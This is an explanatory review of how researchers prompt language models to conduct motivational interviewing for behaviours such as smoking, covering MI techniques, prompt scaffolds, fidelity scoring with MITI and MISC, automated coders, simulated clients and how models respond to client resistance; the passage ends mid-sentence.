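# Prompting Language Models to Deliver Motivational Interviewing: Personas, Therapeutic Frameworks and Few-Shot Examples

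## Motivational interviewing and prompted language models

Motivational interviewing (MI) is a collaborative counselling style for people who are torn about changing a behaviour, such as smoking, drinking or how they eat. The counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for change and leaves the decision to the client. William R. Miller, a clinical psychologist, first described MI in 1983, based on his work with problem drinkers, and later developed it with Stephen Rollnick. More recently, researchers have tried to get general-purpose language models to hold this kind of conversation, often using only written instructions on how to act as a counsellor.

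Suppose a smoker says, "I know I should quit, but a cigarette is the only break I get all day." Many people would reply that patches help a lot of smokers and that a ten-minute walk would be just as good a break. An MI counsellor might say instead, "That's the one part of the day that belongs to you, and you've been thinking it may be time to stop." Even when the advice is good, the smoker is hearing the case for quitting from somebody else, and the natural response is to argue the other side by saying that it rains, the patches itch, or nobody at work goes for walks. Counsellors call the urge to correct the client the "righting reflex". According to SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), a US government treatment manual, acting on it is likely to produce such arguments against change and friction with the counsellor.

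### Ambivalence and how a counsellor works with it

Smokers already know that smoking is harmful. They keep smoking because of ambivalence, which means wanting to stop and wanting to carry on at the same time. MI counsellors regard ambivalence as a normal part of changing rather than as denial. *A Motivational Interviewing Chatbot With Generative Reflections* (Brown, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) puts the share of smokers who are ambivalent at 80%, while *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (Ali, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) puts it at more than half.

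Clients voice both sides of their ambivalence. Change talk is any statement in favour of changing, like "I know I should quit", and sustain talk is any statement in favour of staying the same, like the remark about the only break of the day. Change talk also varies in strength. A client may begin with wishes, reasons or a sense of need, and later make promises or report steps already taken. SAMHSA cites several studies in which clients who voiced more sustain talk had worse results in treatment for substance use, and clients whose change talk outweighed their sustain talk had better ones. Some of that pattern may only reflect where the clients started, since people who are already close to quitting tend to voice more change talk.

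Four core skills, known by the acronym OARS, do most of the work:

- **Open questions** invite a story and not a yes or no. "Tell me about your breaks at work" counts as one, though it is grammatically a statement.
- **Affirmations** name a strength or an effort of the client's. SAMHSA recommends building them around "you", because "I am proud of you" puts the counsellor in the centre.
- **Reflections** give back what the client has said or seems to mean.
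- **Summaries** gather several of the client's statements, chosen for their importance, and end by asking whether anything is missing.

Reflections are the hardest of the four. A simple reflection restates the client's words, as in "Smoking is how you get a break." A complex reflection adds meaning, feeling or a link to something said earlier, so the counsellor has to guess. In SAMHSA's example, a client drinks out of loneliness, which might come from a bereavement, trouble making friends, or having nothing to say to the family. The counsellor picks the most likely explanation based on the rest of the conversation, offers it as a statement and waits. The client may then confirm the guess by carrying on and adding detail, or correct it, which gives the counsellor a more accurate explanation to work with.

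The MI reply to the smoker was a double-sided reflection, a complex reflection that expresses both sides of the ambivalence. SAMHSA's manual recommends joining the two sides with "and" and putting the change talk second. It also recommends following each open question with at least one reflection, preferably two or three, before asking another. The manuals used for scoring sessions express this balance as a ratio of reflections to questions.

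The counsellor can still give advice if the client agrees to hear it. The usual procedure is elicit-provide-elicit. The counsellor would ask the smoker what they already know about nicotine patches and whether they would like to hear more, then give the information neutrally and in small pieces, then ask what they make of it.

A session also moves through four tasks in order. In *engaging*, the counsellor and client build a working relationship. In *focusing*, they agree on the behaviour to discuss, since change talk has to be about a particular behaviour. In *evoking*, the core of MI, the counsellor brings out the client's own reasons for change and helps the client expand on them. In *planning*, they discuss how to go about it. Miller and Rollnick use the term "tasks" in the fourth edition of *Motivational Interviewing*; older texts use "processes". The tasks overlap, and a counsellor may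 have to return to an earlier one. If the counsellor asks "What do you think you will do about your smoking?" and the client answers that quitting would be too hard just now, the client is not ready to plan, and the conversation returns to evoking.

### Why contemplation is the usual target

Many of the people who build MI chatbots also use the transtheoretical model (TTM), a separate theory that divides behaviour change into five stages. Bak, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?*, define them as follows:

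| Stage | Where the person stands |
|---|---|
| Precontemplation | Does not see a problem, or resists the idea of changing |
| Contemplation | Sees the problem and weighs the pros and cons, often with ambivalence |
| Preparation | Intends to start within a month and has taken first steps |
| Action | Made the change within the past six months |
| Maintenance | Has kept the change up for more than six months and works to avoid relapse |

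Most of these systems target clients in contemplation, like the smoker with the cigarette break. Ambivalence is strongest at this stage, and MI is meant to resolve it. There is also a technical reason to target them. In earlier tests cited by Bak and colleagues, language models served people well when they had clear goals and were ready to act, but gave generic or directive replies to people who were still unsure. Bak and colleagues tested their own dietary counselling system, CounselLLM, with people who had no plan to eat better within 30 days but intended to within six months. The smoking studies by Brown and Ali selected people mainly for low confidence that they could quit (5 or less on a scale from 0 to 10), which gave a similar group without using the TTM's definitions.

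Cochrane's *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol, drugs, or both?*, a review from December 2023, pooled 93 randomised trials of motivational interviewing (MI) led by trained humans, with 22,776 participants. Compared with no treatment, MI reduced substance use by 0.48 standard deviations right after the sessions, but that figure comes from six small trials. The reduction was 0.20 standard deviations at short-term follow-up and 0.12 at medium-term follow-up. Compared with usual treatment or another active treatment, MI made little or no difference. The reviewers judged 69 of the 93 trials to be at high risk of bias and had "moderate to no confidence" in the evidence.

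Research on other behaviours has found similar results. *Systematic and Meta-Analyses of Research on Motivational Interviewing* (2026), a running bibliography, describes the results of most pooled analyses as mixed, with small to medium average effects, and adds that many trials documented little or nothing about whether the counsellors were practising MI. A chatbot that perfectly imitated a good MI counsellor would therefore have a modest effect. The main argument for building one is reach, because trained counsellors are expensive and scarce, and smokers usually meet one only after their health has suffered.

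### How a prompt turns a model into a counsellor

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. After its first round of training, on a huge body of writing, it continues whatever text it receives. Given the smoker's remark, it might well produce the next paragraph of a forum post. Instruction tuning then trains it to respond to requests. In the version that Bak and colleagues describe, which OpenAI applied to GPT-3, developers started from examples of instructions being followed and collected human feedback on the model's answers. They used that feedback to train a reward model, a second network that estimates how well people will like an answer. An optimisation algorithm then adjusted the language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that its answers received higher estimates.

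Such a model is a general assistant, which a developer can turn into a counsellor by fine-tuning or prompting. Fine-tuning trains the model further on counselling material, which changes its weights and takes a lot of data and computing power. Prompting changes only the text that the model reads before it answers. Bak and colleagues chose prompting partly because they had few suitable transcripts.

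The main vehicle is the system prompt, a block of text placed before the conversation that tells the model how to behave throughout. In MI systems it usually opens with a counsellor persona, which assigns the model a role, an expertise and a manner. A therapeutic framework may follow, for instance an account of OARS or of the stages of change. Many developers add few-shot examples, sample exchanges for the model to imitate. The three together make up the scaffold. What reaches the model each time the client sends a message looks roughly like this, from top to bottom:

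| Text the model receives | What it might contain for the smoker | From one turn to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a warm, patient counsellor trained in MI" | Stays the same |
| Framework | What OARS means; when to offer advice; when to start planning | Stays the same |
| Few-shot examples | Ambivalent remarks from other clients, each with a good reply | Stays the same |
| Conversation so far | The client's earlier messages and the model's earlier replies | Grows |
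| Latest message | The remark about the cigarette break | New each time |
| Cue to answer | A marker that opens the counsellor's turn | Stays the same |

The model retains nothing between turns. For every reply, the surrounding program sends it the scaffold and the whole stored conversation, then adds the model's answer to that conversation. The model's earlier replies therefore become part of its input, alongside the examples the developer chose. Because the scaffold stays the same length while the conversation grows, the instructions make up a shrinking share of the text.

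Developers can limit that growth by dropping old turns. CounselLLM, which runs on Meta's small open model Llama 3 8B, keeps only the latest five or six. This is a particular problem for MI. If a client mentions a father's heart attack in the second minute, that turn is no longer in the prompt six turns later, so the model cannot link a reflection to it or include it in a closing summary. CounselLLM also has no separate component that records how ready the client is to change, so the model has to infer this at every turn from the few exchanges still in the prompt.

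### From scripts to generated counselling

Attempts to automate this kind of conversation are much older than language models. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, matched keywords and turned the user's words back as questions to imitate a therapist in the style of Carl Rogers, whose person-centred counselling is also the root of MI. The MI chatbots of the late 2010s and early 2020s could interpret more of what users typed, but their replies were still scripted. In *Engaging Unmotivated Smokers to Move Toward Quitting*, Almusharraf, Rose and Selby (2020) built one for ambivalent smokers that used classifiers to sort what the smoker had typed and then selected a prewritten response.

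A script guarantees that every line is proper MI, but reflections written in advance cannot respond closely to what a client says. Brown and colleagues describe a stress-management chatbot that Park and colleagues tested with 30 graduate students, who liked its questions but were dissatisfied with its reflections. They also describe an experiment by He and colleagues, in which 153 participants talked to either a scripted MI chatbot or a scripted chatbot without MI. The two groups did not differ significantly in engagement, bond with the chatbot or perceived empathy. A plausible explanation is that scripting had removed the part of MI that clients would notice.

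Brown and colleagues therefore kept the questions scripted and used a language model only for the reflections. Their chatbot, MIBot v5.2, asked smokers what they liked most about smoking, what they liked least, what they would like to change, what that change would look like and what steps it would take. After each answer, it generated a reflection using GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that the team had fine-tuned on sets of question, answer and good reflection. Under the team's strict rating scheme, only 55% of the model's reflections were consistent with MI. A typical error was to tell a smoker who wanted to quit that they wanted to go on smoking. A second network filtered out some of the bad reflections. Smokers' confidence rose by 1.0 points with an earlier version that asked the questions and replied only "Thank you", which was most of the 1.2 to 1.3 point gain seen with the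 versions that gave reflections. However, each version had a different group of participants, and they were not randomly assigned.

The team tested v5.2 in November 2022, about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of ChatGPT Exposure on User Interactions*, repeated the test with the identical chatbot six months later and found that the new participants were less satisfied and perceived less empathy. The comparison cannot prove that ChatGPT was the cause, because the two groups were different people, but 64% of the new participants had used ChatGPT by then, and the chatbot's fixed sequence of questions may well have looked dated. In *Generation of Backward-Looking Complex Reflections* (2024), the MIBot project moved to a stronger model, GPT-4, and used it to write reflections that refer to earlier parts of the conversation.

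Fully generated counselling, with no scripted lines, appeared the same year. Ali and colleagues name two forerunners from 2024. Steenstra and colleagues built a virtual agent for alcohol counselling, and Xie and colleagues built a system that learns MI strategies from a few demonstration dialogues. MIBot v6.3A, by Ali and colleagues, followed in 2025 as the first fully generative MI chatbot for smokers. It replaced the script with a single long prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o. CounselLLM also appeared in 2025.

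Without the script, the prompt also has to control the timing. MIBot v5.2 asked about next steps at the same point in every conversation, whether or not the smoker was closer to a decision. A fully generative counsellor can wait until sustain talk has subsided, as a human would, but only if the prompt includes an instruction to wait and the model can detect when this has happened.

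## How a model's counselling is scored

Researchers need numbers they can compare across prompts and models, and most use the methods that trainers apply to human counsellors. A coder labels what the counsellor did in each turn, converts the labels into a few ratios, and may also rate the session as a whole. The rules come from two manuals, the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI), which covers only the counsellor, and the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC), which also covers the client. Both measure MI fidelity, which is how closely the counselling matches MI.

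### Global scores and behaviour counts

Moyers, Manuel and Ernst (2015), in *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1*, ask the coder to write down the change goal (here, quitting smoking) and then listen to a random 20-minute segment. The coder gives four global scores from 1 to 5, starting from 3 and moving up or down:

| Global score | A counsellor who scores 1 | A counsellor who scores 5 |
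|---|---|---|
| Cultivating change talk | Supplies the reasons for change, or ignores the client's own | Builds up the client's own reasons over a series of exchanges |
| Softening sustain talk | Asks for arguments against change and explores them | Steers away from them, for instance with a double-sided reflection that ends on change talk |
| Partnership | Acts as the expert and lays out the plan | Lets the client's ideas shape the session |
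| Empathy | Asks only for facts | Understands what the client means but has not yet said |

The average of the first two is the technical score, and the average of the last two is the relational score. Moyers and colleagues separate empathy from warmth and support, so a friendly counsellor who keeps misreading the client should score low on empathy. This distinction is useful for scoring language models, which easily produce warm phrases.

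To count behaviours, the coder splits each turn into utterances (complete thoughts) and gives each utterance at most one code. There are ten codes: question, simple reflection, complex reflection, affirmation, seeking collaboration, emphasising autonomy, giving information, persuading with permission, persuading without permission, and confronting. Only the last two count as violations of MI. If the coder can't decide whether a reflection is simple or complex, they must choose simple. "Way to go!" is too general to receive a code, and the coder usually stops counting affirmations after two or three in a session, so a chatbot gains little by praising every message.

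### The four ratios

Houck, Moyers and colleagues, in *Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) 2.5*, have the coder label the client's utterances too. Each one is change talk, sustain talk or neutral, and the coder also notes its type, such as a desire ("I want to quit"), an ability, a reason, a need, a commitment or a step already taken. Four ratios summarise the labels:

- **Reflection-to-question ratio (R:Q)** = reflections ÷ questions
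- **Percentage of complex reflections** = complex reflections ÷ all reflections
- **Percentage MI-consistent** = MI-consistent utterances ÷ (MI-consistent + MI-inconsistent utterances)
- **Percentage of change talk** = change talk ÷ (change talk + sustain talk)

Both manuals use the first two ratios, and the other two come from the MISC. In the MISC, MI-consistent utterances are reflections, open questions, affirmations, expressions of support, reminders that the client is in control, and advice or concerns offered with permission. Unrequested advice or concerns, confrontation, orders and warnings are MI-inconsistent. Closed questions, plain information and neutral client remarks are left out of the percentages.

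Suppose a counsellor talking to the smoker produces ten utterances: four complex reflections, two simple reflections, three open questions and one piece of unrequested advice. The smoker also produces ten, six of change talk and four of sustain talk. If each utterance is a turn of its own, the scores come out as follows, next to the thresholds for basic competence ("fair") and proficiency ("good") that Moyers and colleagues suggest:

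| Measure | Fair | Good | This session |
|---|---|---|---|
| R:Q | 1:1 | 2:1 | 6 ÷ 3 = 2.0 |
| Complex reflections | 40% | 50% | 4 ÷ 6 = 67% |
| MI-consistent | No MITI threshold | No MITI threshold | 9 ÷ 10 = 90% |
| Change talk | No MITI threshold | No MITI threshold | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% |
| Technical score | 3 | 4 | Needs a rating of the whole session |
| Relational score | 3.5 | 4 | Needs a rating of the whole session |

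The thresholds are based on expert opinion. Moyers and colleagues wrote in 2015 that no data yet supported them, and *From Persuasion to Partnership*, a 2026 review of MI in veterinary practice, still attributes them to expert consensus.

The scores also depend on how the counsellor groups utterances into turns. MITI coders give each turn at most one reflection code and one question code, and they code the reflection as complex if any reflection in the turn is complex. If the counsellor delivers the same six reflections in three turns of two, each with at least one complex reflection, a MITI coder records three complex reflections and no simple ones. R:Q drops from 2.0 to 1.0 and the percentage of complex reflections rises from 67% to 100%, though the counsellor's words are the same. Chatbots often put several sentences into one message, so a chatbot's MITI and MISC ratios may differ for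 this reason alone.

Researchers also adjust the formulas. When scoring MIBot, Ali and colleagues count all questions as MI-consistent, not only the open ones. They expect little effect, because neither MIBot nor good human counsellors ask many closed questions. The change could matter a great deal for a worse counsellor. One who asked ten closed questions and gave one piece of unrequested advice would score 0% under the standard formula and 91% under theirs.

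### What clients report

A coder's labels leave out the client's own opinion, so many studies add questionnaires. The readiness ruler has three questions, each answered from 0 to 10: how important it is to the client to change, how confident they are of succeeding, and how ready they are to start now. Ali and colleagues asked them before the conversation, just after it and a week later. They used confidence as their main measure because it predicts better than the other two answers whether smokers later quit. If a client gives one of these ratings during the session, MISC coders label 0 to 4 as sustain talk, 5 as neutral and 6 to 10 as change talk. A smoker whose confidence rises from 2 to 4 has therefore improved on the ruler, but both answers are labelled sustain talk.

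The CARE scale (Consultation and Relational Empathy) measures how much empathy the client perceived. Its ten questions, worth up to 5 points each, cover topics such as whether the counsellor showed interest in the client as a whole person and helped to make a plan. Human professionals score close to the top. In a study that Ali and colleagues cite, nurses averaged 46, and 48% of their ratings were a perfect 50, so the scale does little to distinguish between good counsellors. CARE and the MITI's empathy score can also differ, because a client may feel understood by a counsellor whose reflections a coder would call shallow.

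### Coding by machine

Human coding is slow and expensive. According to *Primary care nurses' performance in motivational interviewing*, coders needed more than 40 hours of training to use an earlier version of the MITI reliably, and probably weekly group practice after that. For *GPTCoach* (2024), a study of a chatbot that coaches people on physical activity, the researchers hired experienced MITI coders through a training agency. Three coders independently coded each of 16 transcripts, then met to recode the segments where they disagreed substantially. They knew the counsellor was a machine because the chatbot tells its users so.

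Trained raters can still disagree. In *Testing implementation support for evidence-based programs in community settings*, a trial of a prevention programme delivered by people, the researchers relied on the MITI's behaviour counts and dropped its global ratings from their analysis because the raters agreed too little on them.

AutoMISC, which Ali and colleagues built to score MIBot, uses two prompted copies of GPT-4o. One splits each turn into utterances, and the other classifies each utterance, with the five previous turns as context. The context is necessary because "Maybe after the holidays" could be a promise to quit or a way of putting it off, depending on what came before. The classifier sorts counsellor utterances into five groups (reflection, question, other MI-consistent, MI-inconsistent, and everything else) and client utterances into three (change talk, sustain talk and neutral).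 The program then calculates the ratios.

To check it, two MI clinicians and two team members without clinical expertise labelled the 821 utterances in ten transcripts by hand. The team measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.68 for the counsellor's utterances and 0.67 for the client's, which researchers conventionally call substantial agreement.

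Those figures apply to the broad groups of codes. In a later thesis, *Automated Coding of Counsellor and Client Behaviours in Motivational Interviewing Transcripts*, Ali (2025) tested AutoMISC with the newer GPT-4.1 on the MISC's finer codes, 19 for the counsellor and 17 for the client. AutoMISC matched the human consensus on 70% of utterances. Its macro F1 score, which gives a rare code as much weight as a common one, was only about 0.42, so it handles common codes far better than rare ones. That is a drawback for safety, because confrontations and warnings are rare in a well-behaved chatbot.

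Errors on single utterances matter less once they are averaged over a session. Ali used the summary scores to predict whether sessions in a public collection of MI demonstrations were good or poor, and was right 87% of the time. Ali and colleagues had already run AutoMISC on the same collection, where the 155 good sessions averaged 92% MI-consistent, an R:Q of 2.3 and 53% change talk, while the 104 poor ones averaged 48%, 0.7 and 23%. The scores may still be too coarse to rank two competent prompts. The R:Q of the good sessions had a standard deviation of 5.7, more than twice its mean, because the ratio rises sharply when a counsellor asks very few questions.

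The MISC is harder to apply to text because it was made for recorded speech, where the voice rises on the question "You've tried to quit before?" and falls on the reflection "You've tried to quit before." In a chat window, only the punctuation distinguishes the two, so it determines whether the sentence counts as a question or a reflection in the R:Q.

### A judge for single replies

*Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) scores single replies instead of whole sessions, to study how models respond when a client argues against change and whether further training improves the response. A language model judges each reply on two scales from 0 to 3. *Goal persistence* measures whether the reply keeps the conversation on the change that the client came to discuss. *Relational attunement* measures whether it reflects the client's position and respects their freedom to choose. If the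 client came to discuss smoking, a lecture on lung cancer can score 3 on persistence and 0 on attunement, while a warm reply that drops the subject can score 0 on persistence and 3 on attunement.

The first version of the persistence scale was unreliable at the boundary between 1, for a reply that drifts from the topic of change, and 2, for one that maintains it. Two judge models from different developers agreed on that boundary with a kappa of only 0.33, and one consistently gave lower scores. Chen and colleagues concluded that the distinction between "drifting" and "implicitly maintaining" the topic was too subjective, so they added a rule that a judge may give 2 or more only if it can quote the words in the reply that maintain the topic. Kappa rose to 0.60. Under this rule, a kind reply such as "That sounds really hard" cannot score 2 in a conversation about smoking, because none of its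 words refer to smoking.

The two kappas come from different sets of replies, 310 for the old rule and 491 for the new one, so the new rule may not account for the whole gain. But agreement on attunement, where the instructions stayed the same, fell from 0.86 to 0.74 between the two sets. The second set was evidently not easier to judge in general, so the new rule is the most likely explanation for the gain.

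Chen and colleagues then gave 96 of the replies to three coders, each with two years of counselling training. The coders barely agreed on persistence, with an average weighted kappa (which gives partial credit for near misses) of 0.13, compared with 0.42 on attunement. When the two scales were combined to sort each reply into one of four types, Fleiss' kappa was 0.11. Much of the disagreement came from one coder who gave pushy replies high persistence scores, while the other two agreed reasonably well (0.52 on the four types). Either that coder misunderstood the scale, or persistence and pushiness are hard to tell apart in a single reply. Chen and colleagues lean towards the first explanation but acknowledge that scoring one turn is part of the problem, since a reply that seems to give in may be a deliberate concession that helps three turns later.

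The two judge models agreed with each other on persistence far more (0.73) than the human coders did, but they may share a bias, so their agreement doesn't show that their scores are right. The judge's agreement with the consensus of the three coders was 0.38 on persistence and 0.54 on attunement. It did better when it only had to pick the better of two replies, matching the human majority on 76% of the decided pairs for persistence and 71% for attunement. Chen and colleagues therefore base their results on such comparisons. They also tested the judge on replies by real counsellors. Replies from sessions that experts had rated as good MI averaged 1.56 on attunement, compared with 0.49 for replies from poor sessions. The replies from poor sessions scored slightly higher on persistence, as one would expect from counsellors who push.

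The attunement scores are solid enough to use in aggregate. A single persistence score for a single reply means very little.

### Simulated clients

All of these methods need conversations to score. Recruiting smokers takes time and money, and exposing them to an untested counsellor is hard to justify, so developers often have a second language model play the client. While writing MIBot's prompt, Ali and colleagues gave a copy of the model a smoker's life story, let it talk to the chatbot, and had clinicians read the conversations.

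Simulated clients are too easy to persuade. Developers train language models to be agreeable, so a model playing a reluctant smoker tends to agree to change after a few kind words. Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling*, found simulated clients who agreed to change for reasons unrelated to their assigned motivation, dropped their assigned beliefs, accepted plans they were supposed to dislike, or were more open to persuasion than their profile allowed. Their simulator tracks the client's stage of change and sets one of five levels of receptivity. At each turn, it picks a type of response, such as denying, hesitating or blaming, partly according to how often real clients in that state responded that way, and then the model writes the words. The client moves from precontemplation to contemplation when the counsellor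 mentions the client's hidden motivation, which is an odd trigger because in MI the client is meant to voice it.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, published a stricter simulator in August 2026. Evoke-Sim covers only the evoking task, which it divides into three stages:

1. The counsellor must bring out at least one reason to quit and one barrier.
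2. Change talk must come to outweigh sustain talk. A running score over the last ten turns rises with each piece of change talk and falls with each piece of sustain talk, and has to reach 3.
3. The client discusses possible next steps and commits to one.

Each of the 83 clients has a profile drawn from a real smoker's conversation with MIBot. The model that writes the client's lines is given only the background at first. Fixed rules release the client's reasons, barriers and next steps, at most one per turn, and only when the counsellor asks about that kind of information at a suitable stage. If the counsellor asks for three kinds at once, the client reveals nothing new. If the counsellor argues, the client refuses or responds with sustain talk. The client ends the conversation if the counsellor keeps pressing for a commitment too early, or if sustain talk comes to dominate.

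Zhu and colleagues ran three counsellors, all running on GPT-5.2, with these clients and with ordinary clients who had the full profile from the start. The first, MINA, had instructions to be confrontational. The second was MIBot v6.3A. The third, MI-Evoke, added turn-by-turn guidance on strategy to MIBot's prompt.

| | MINA (confrontational) | MIBot v6.3A | MI-Evoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client commits, ordinary clients | 89% | 94% | 100% |
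| Client commits, Evoke-Sim | 0% | 23% | 99% |
| Complex reflections, Evoke-Sim | 68% | 96% | 86% |
| R:Q, Evoke-Sim | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Persuading or confronting, times per session, Evoke-Sim | 12.5 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Deliberately bad counselling worked with ordinary clients 89% of the time. It also scored 3.9 out of 5 for cultivating change talk, presumably because the clients kept producing change talk whatever MINA did. A good score with such clients is therefore almost no evidence of the counsellor's skill.

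MI-Evoke's 99% overstates its performance, because Evoke-Sim gives that counsellor its internal signals about the client's stage, which no counsellor has with a real person. A judge model also found that Evoke-Sim's clients stated facts outside their profiles in 47% of their turns, compared with 55% for ordinary simulated clients and 7% for real smokers, who were checked against their own profiles.

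### What the counts miss

MINA's 68% complex reflections would pass as "good" under the MITI, even though the meaning that a complex reflection adds can be hostile or mistaken. MINA does badly on the other MITI measures. It persuaded or confronted 12.5 times per session and scored close to 1 on all four global scores with Evoke-Sim's clients. Flagrantly bad counselling therefore shows up in a full set of scores, but may not show up in a single ratio. It is much harder to tell a competent counsellor from a better one. MI-Evoke's R:Q of 0.63 is below MIBot's 0.90 and even below the "fair" threshold, yet MI-Evoke got far more clients to commit.

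A counsellor can reflect skilfully without moving the client towards change, as MIBot's result with Evoke-Sim shows. It drew out 90% of the clients' barriers but only 32% of their reasons to quit, and its average conversation ended with slightly more sustain talk than change talk. In the MITI manual, Moyers and colleagues give low marks for softening sustain talk to counsellors who dwell on barriers, even if they use open questions and good reflections. MIBot scored 2.9 on that measure, against 4.5 for empathy. The problem showed in the global scores but not in the ratios, although the global scores are the part of the MITI that the human raters in the prevention trial could not agree on.

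**Timing.** The ratios don't account for order. In the worked example, the smoker would score 60% whether the four pieces of sustain talk came before or after the six of change talk. The MISC preserves the order of the codes, so a score could use it. Ali gave each client utterance a motivation score and measured the slope over the session. The slope correlated weakly with the change in the smokers' confidence a week later (0.28 for MIBot v6.3A, and 0.20 for a second version, just short of statistical significance). The counsellor's timing matters too. Advice about patches has the client's permission if it comes after the client has asked how people quit, but not if it comes in the first minute, so the MITI codes the two differently. It has no code for a planning question that comes too early, and counts it as an ordinary question.

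None of the four ratios measures length. A message with one complex reflection, one open question and a paragraph of neutral facts about nicotine gets the same ratios as it would without the paragraph, because none of them counts "giving information". Unlike a human counsellor, a chatbot is not limited by the length of a session. The clinicians who worked on MIBot read transcripts from its early versions and found them wordy enough to overwhelm a client.

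## Default habits of instruction-tuned models when a client resists

MI counsellors learn to "roll with resistance" when a client argues for staying the same. They reflect the objection accurately, make clear that the choice is the client's, and keep the possible change in the conversation. MI rules out arguing back, and dropping the subject leaves the client where they started. To write a prompt that gets a model to roll with resistance, a developer first has to know how the model responds by default.

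### Solving the problem too early

Chiu, Sharma and colleagues studied these habits early on with BOLT, a testing framework they introduced in *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (2024). They took a short prompt, modelled on ones shared in Reddit mental health forums, that told the model to act as a professional therapist. They adapted it to MI and gave it to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2. The models wrote the next counsellor reply at points in real transcripts, and also held whole conversations with clients played by GPT-4. A prompted classifier then labelled the replies with any of 13 behaviours, such as reflecting an emotion or solving a problem. For comparison, the team ran the classifier on the good and poor human sessions that Ali later used to test AutoMISC.

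All four models offered problem-solving more often than the therapists did, including the therapists in the poor sessions. GPT-4 exceeded the human average by 32 percentage points, and the smaller Llama 2 exceeded it by 8.5. Even when a client shared a negative emotion, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the larger Llama 2 offered 14 to 18 points more problem-solving than the average therapist. Good therapists reflected the emotion more than poor ones did at these moments. When a client defended an unhealthy habit, these three models asked 7 to 9 points fewer questions about feelings than the average therapist. They also started planning about two to three turns earlier.

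The models reflected clients' needs and strengths more often than even the good therapists did. A single reply could receive several labels, so one that acknowledged the smoker's need for a break and then listed four other ways to get one would count as both reflection and problem-solving.

Chiu and colleagues think the likely cause is training on human feedback, which rewards a model when people without expertise in therapy judge its next answer helpful, but they did not test this. Their classifier was also rough (a macro F1 of 58% on the therapist behaviours), so the small differences are less reliable than the large gap in problem-solving.

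The team then tried to correct three habits by adding a prompt instruction for each, such as "focus less on offering possible solutions to client's problem". The table shows how often each habit occurred before and after.

| Added instruction | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask more about the client's experiences | 30% → 57% | 31% → 44% | 48% → 47% | 40% → 32% |
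| Offer fewer solutions | 48% → 27% | 40% → 39% | 34% → 20% | 28% → 12% |
| Validate and reassure less | 22% → 11% | 22% → 21% | 10% → 5% | 14% → 5% |

Only GPT-4 followed all three instructions, and even it responded with problem-solving about a quarter of the time. GPT-3.5 would increase a behavior when asked but rarely reduce one, and the Llama models showed the opposite pattern. These models are several generations old, so the figures are out of date, but developers still can't assume that an instruction that works on one model will work on another.

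### Advice for people who have not decided

Advice suits a client who is ready to act, so some of the damage depends on whether the model can tell who is ready. In *The potential and limitations of large language models*, Bak and Chin (2024) tested this in ChatGPT, Google Bard and Llama 2 with 25 scenarios, covering five health topics at each of the five TTM stages. The TTM describes processes that help a person move from each stage to the next, and the researchers checked how many of these the models' answers covered. The answers gave people in preparation enough to move into action, but for people in precontemplation and contemplation they covered only about 20% to 30% of the processes.

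In the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Large language models can't effectively recognize users' motivation*, Chin says this is because people at different stages word their questions in much the same way. "How do I start exercising?" could come from someone who has just bought running shoes or someone who has been putting it off for years, and a counsellor would ask questions to find out which.

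A model can cover the TTM's processes without delivering good MI, though. The university's account suggests that someone who resists exercise would benefit more from help weighing the consequences of a sedentary life than from information about joining a gym. An MI counsellor would want the client to name those consequences, but a model could score higher on Bak and Chin's measure by lecturing more about them.

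### Confrontation and capitulation

BOLT counted behaviours without asking whether a reply kept the possible change in view. Chen and colleagues scored exactly that as goal persistence, alongside relational attunement, or respect for the client's position and freedom to choose. Counting 2 or more out of 3 as high on either scale gives four types of reply. For the smoker whose cigarette is the only break of the day, they might look like this:

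| | Low attunement | High attunement |
|---|---|---|
| **High persistence** | *Confrontation:* "You could take a walk instead. Those cigarettes are ruining your lungs." | *Rolling with resistance:* "That break matters to you, and part of you still wants to quit. What would you want to keep if you did?" |
| **Low persistence** | *Collapse:* "I see. And how are things at home?" | *Capitulation:* "It's the one moment that's really yours. There's no need to change anything." |

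"Confrontation" is broader here than in the MITI because it includes ordinary unsolicited advice. It would probably include much of the problem-solving in BOLT.

Chen and colleagues took 452 moments of sustain talk from AnnoMI, a public collection of 133 demonstration sessions, and had three small open models write the counsellor's next reply. The prompt named the topic and the client's goal and asked for one to four sentences, with no mention of MI. An automatic judge sorted the replies:

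| Model | Rolls with resistance | Confronts | Capitulates | Collapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 35% | 8.5% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 60% | 3% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 24% | 7% | 14% |

When a client pushed back, these models mostly pushed harder instead of giving in. Chen and colleagues attribute this to training that makes models helpful and assertive. Chiu and colleagues explain the models' tendency to problem-solve in much the same way.

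The models generated these replies with high randomness, which brings out more failures. When Qwen3-8B always chose its most probable next word, it rolled with resistance in 85% of the 142 test cases. The table is therefore better evidence of how the models fail than of how often a client would encounter a failure.

### Larger and newer models

Three tests from 2026 cover bigger models, though none repeats Chen and colleagues' measurement. In the most encouraging one, *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a detailed MI prompt that they had refined over several rounds. The models then wrote the counsellor's lines in 96 handcrafted sessions about alcohol or tobacco. Human coders using the MITI found that no model confronted clients or persuaded them without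 permission.

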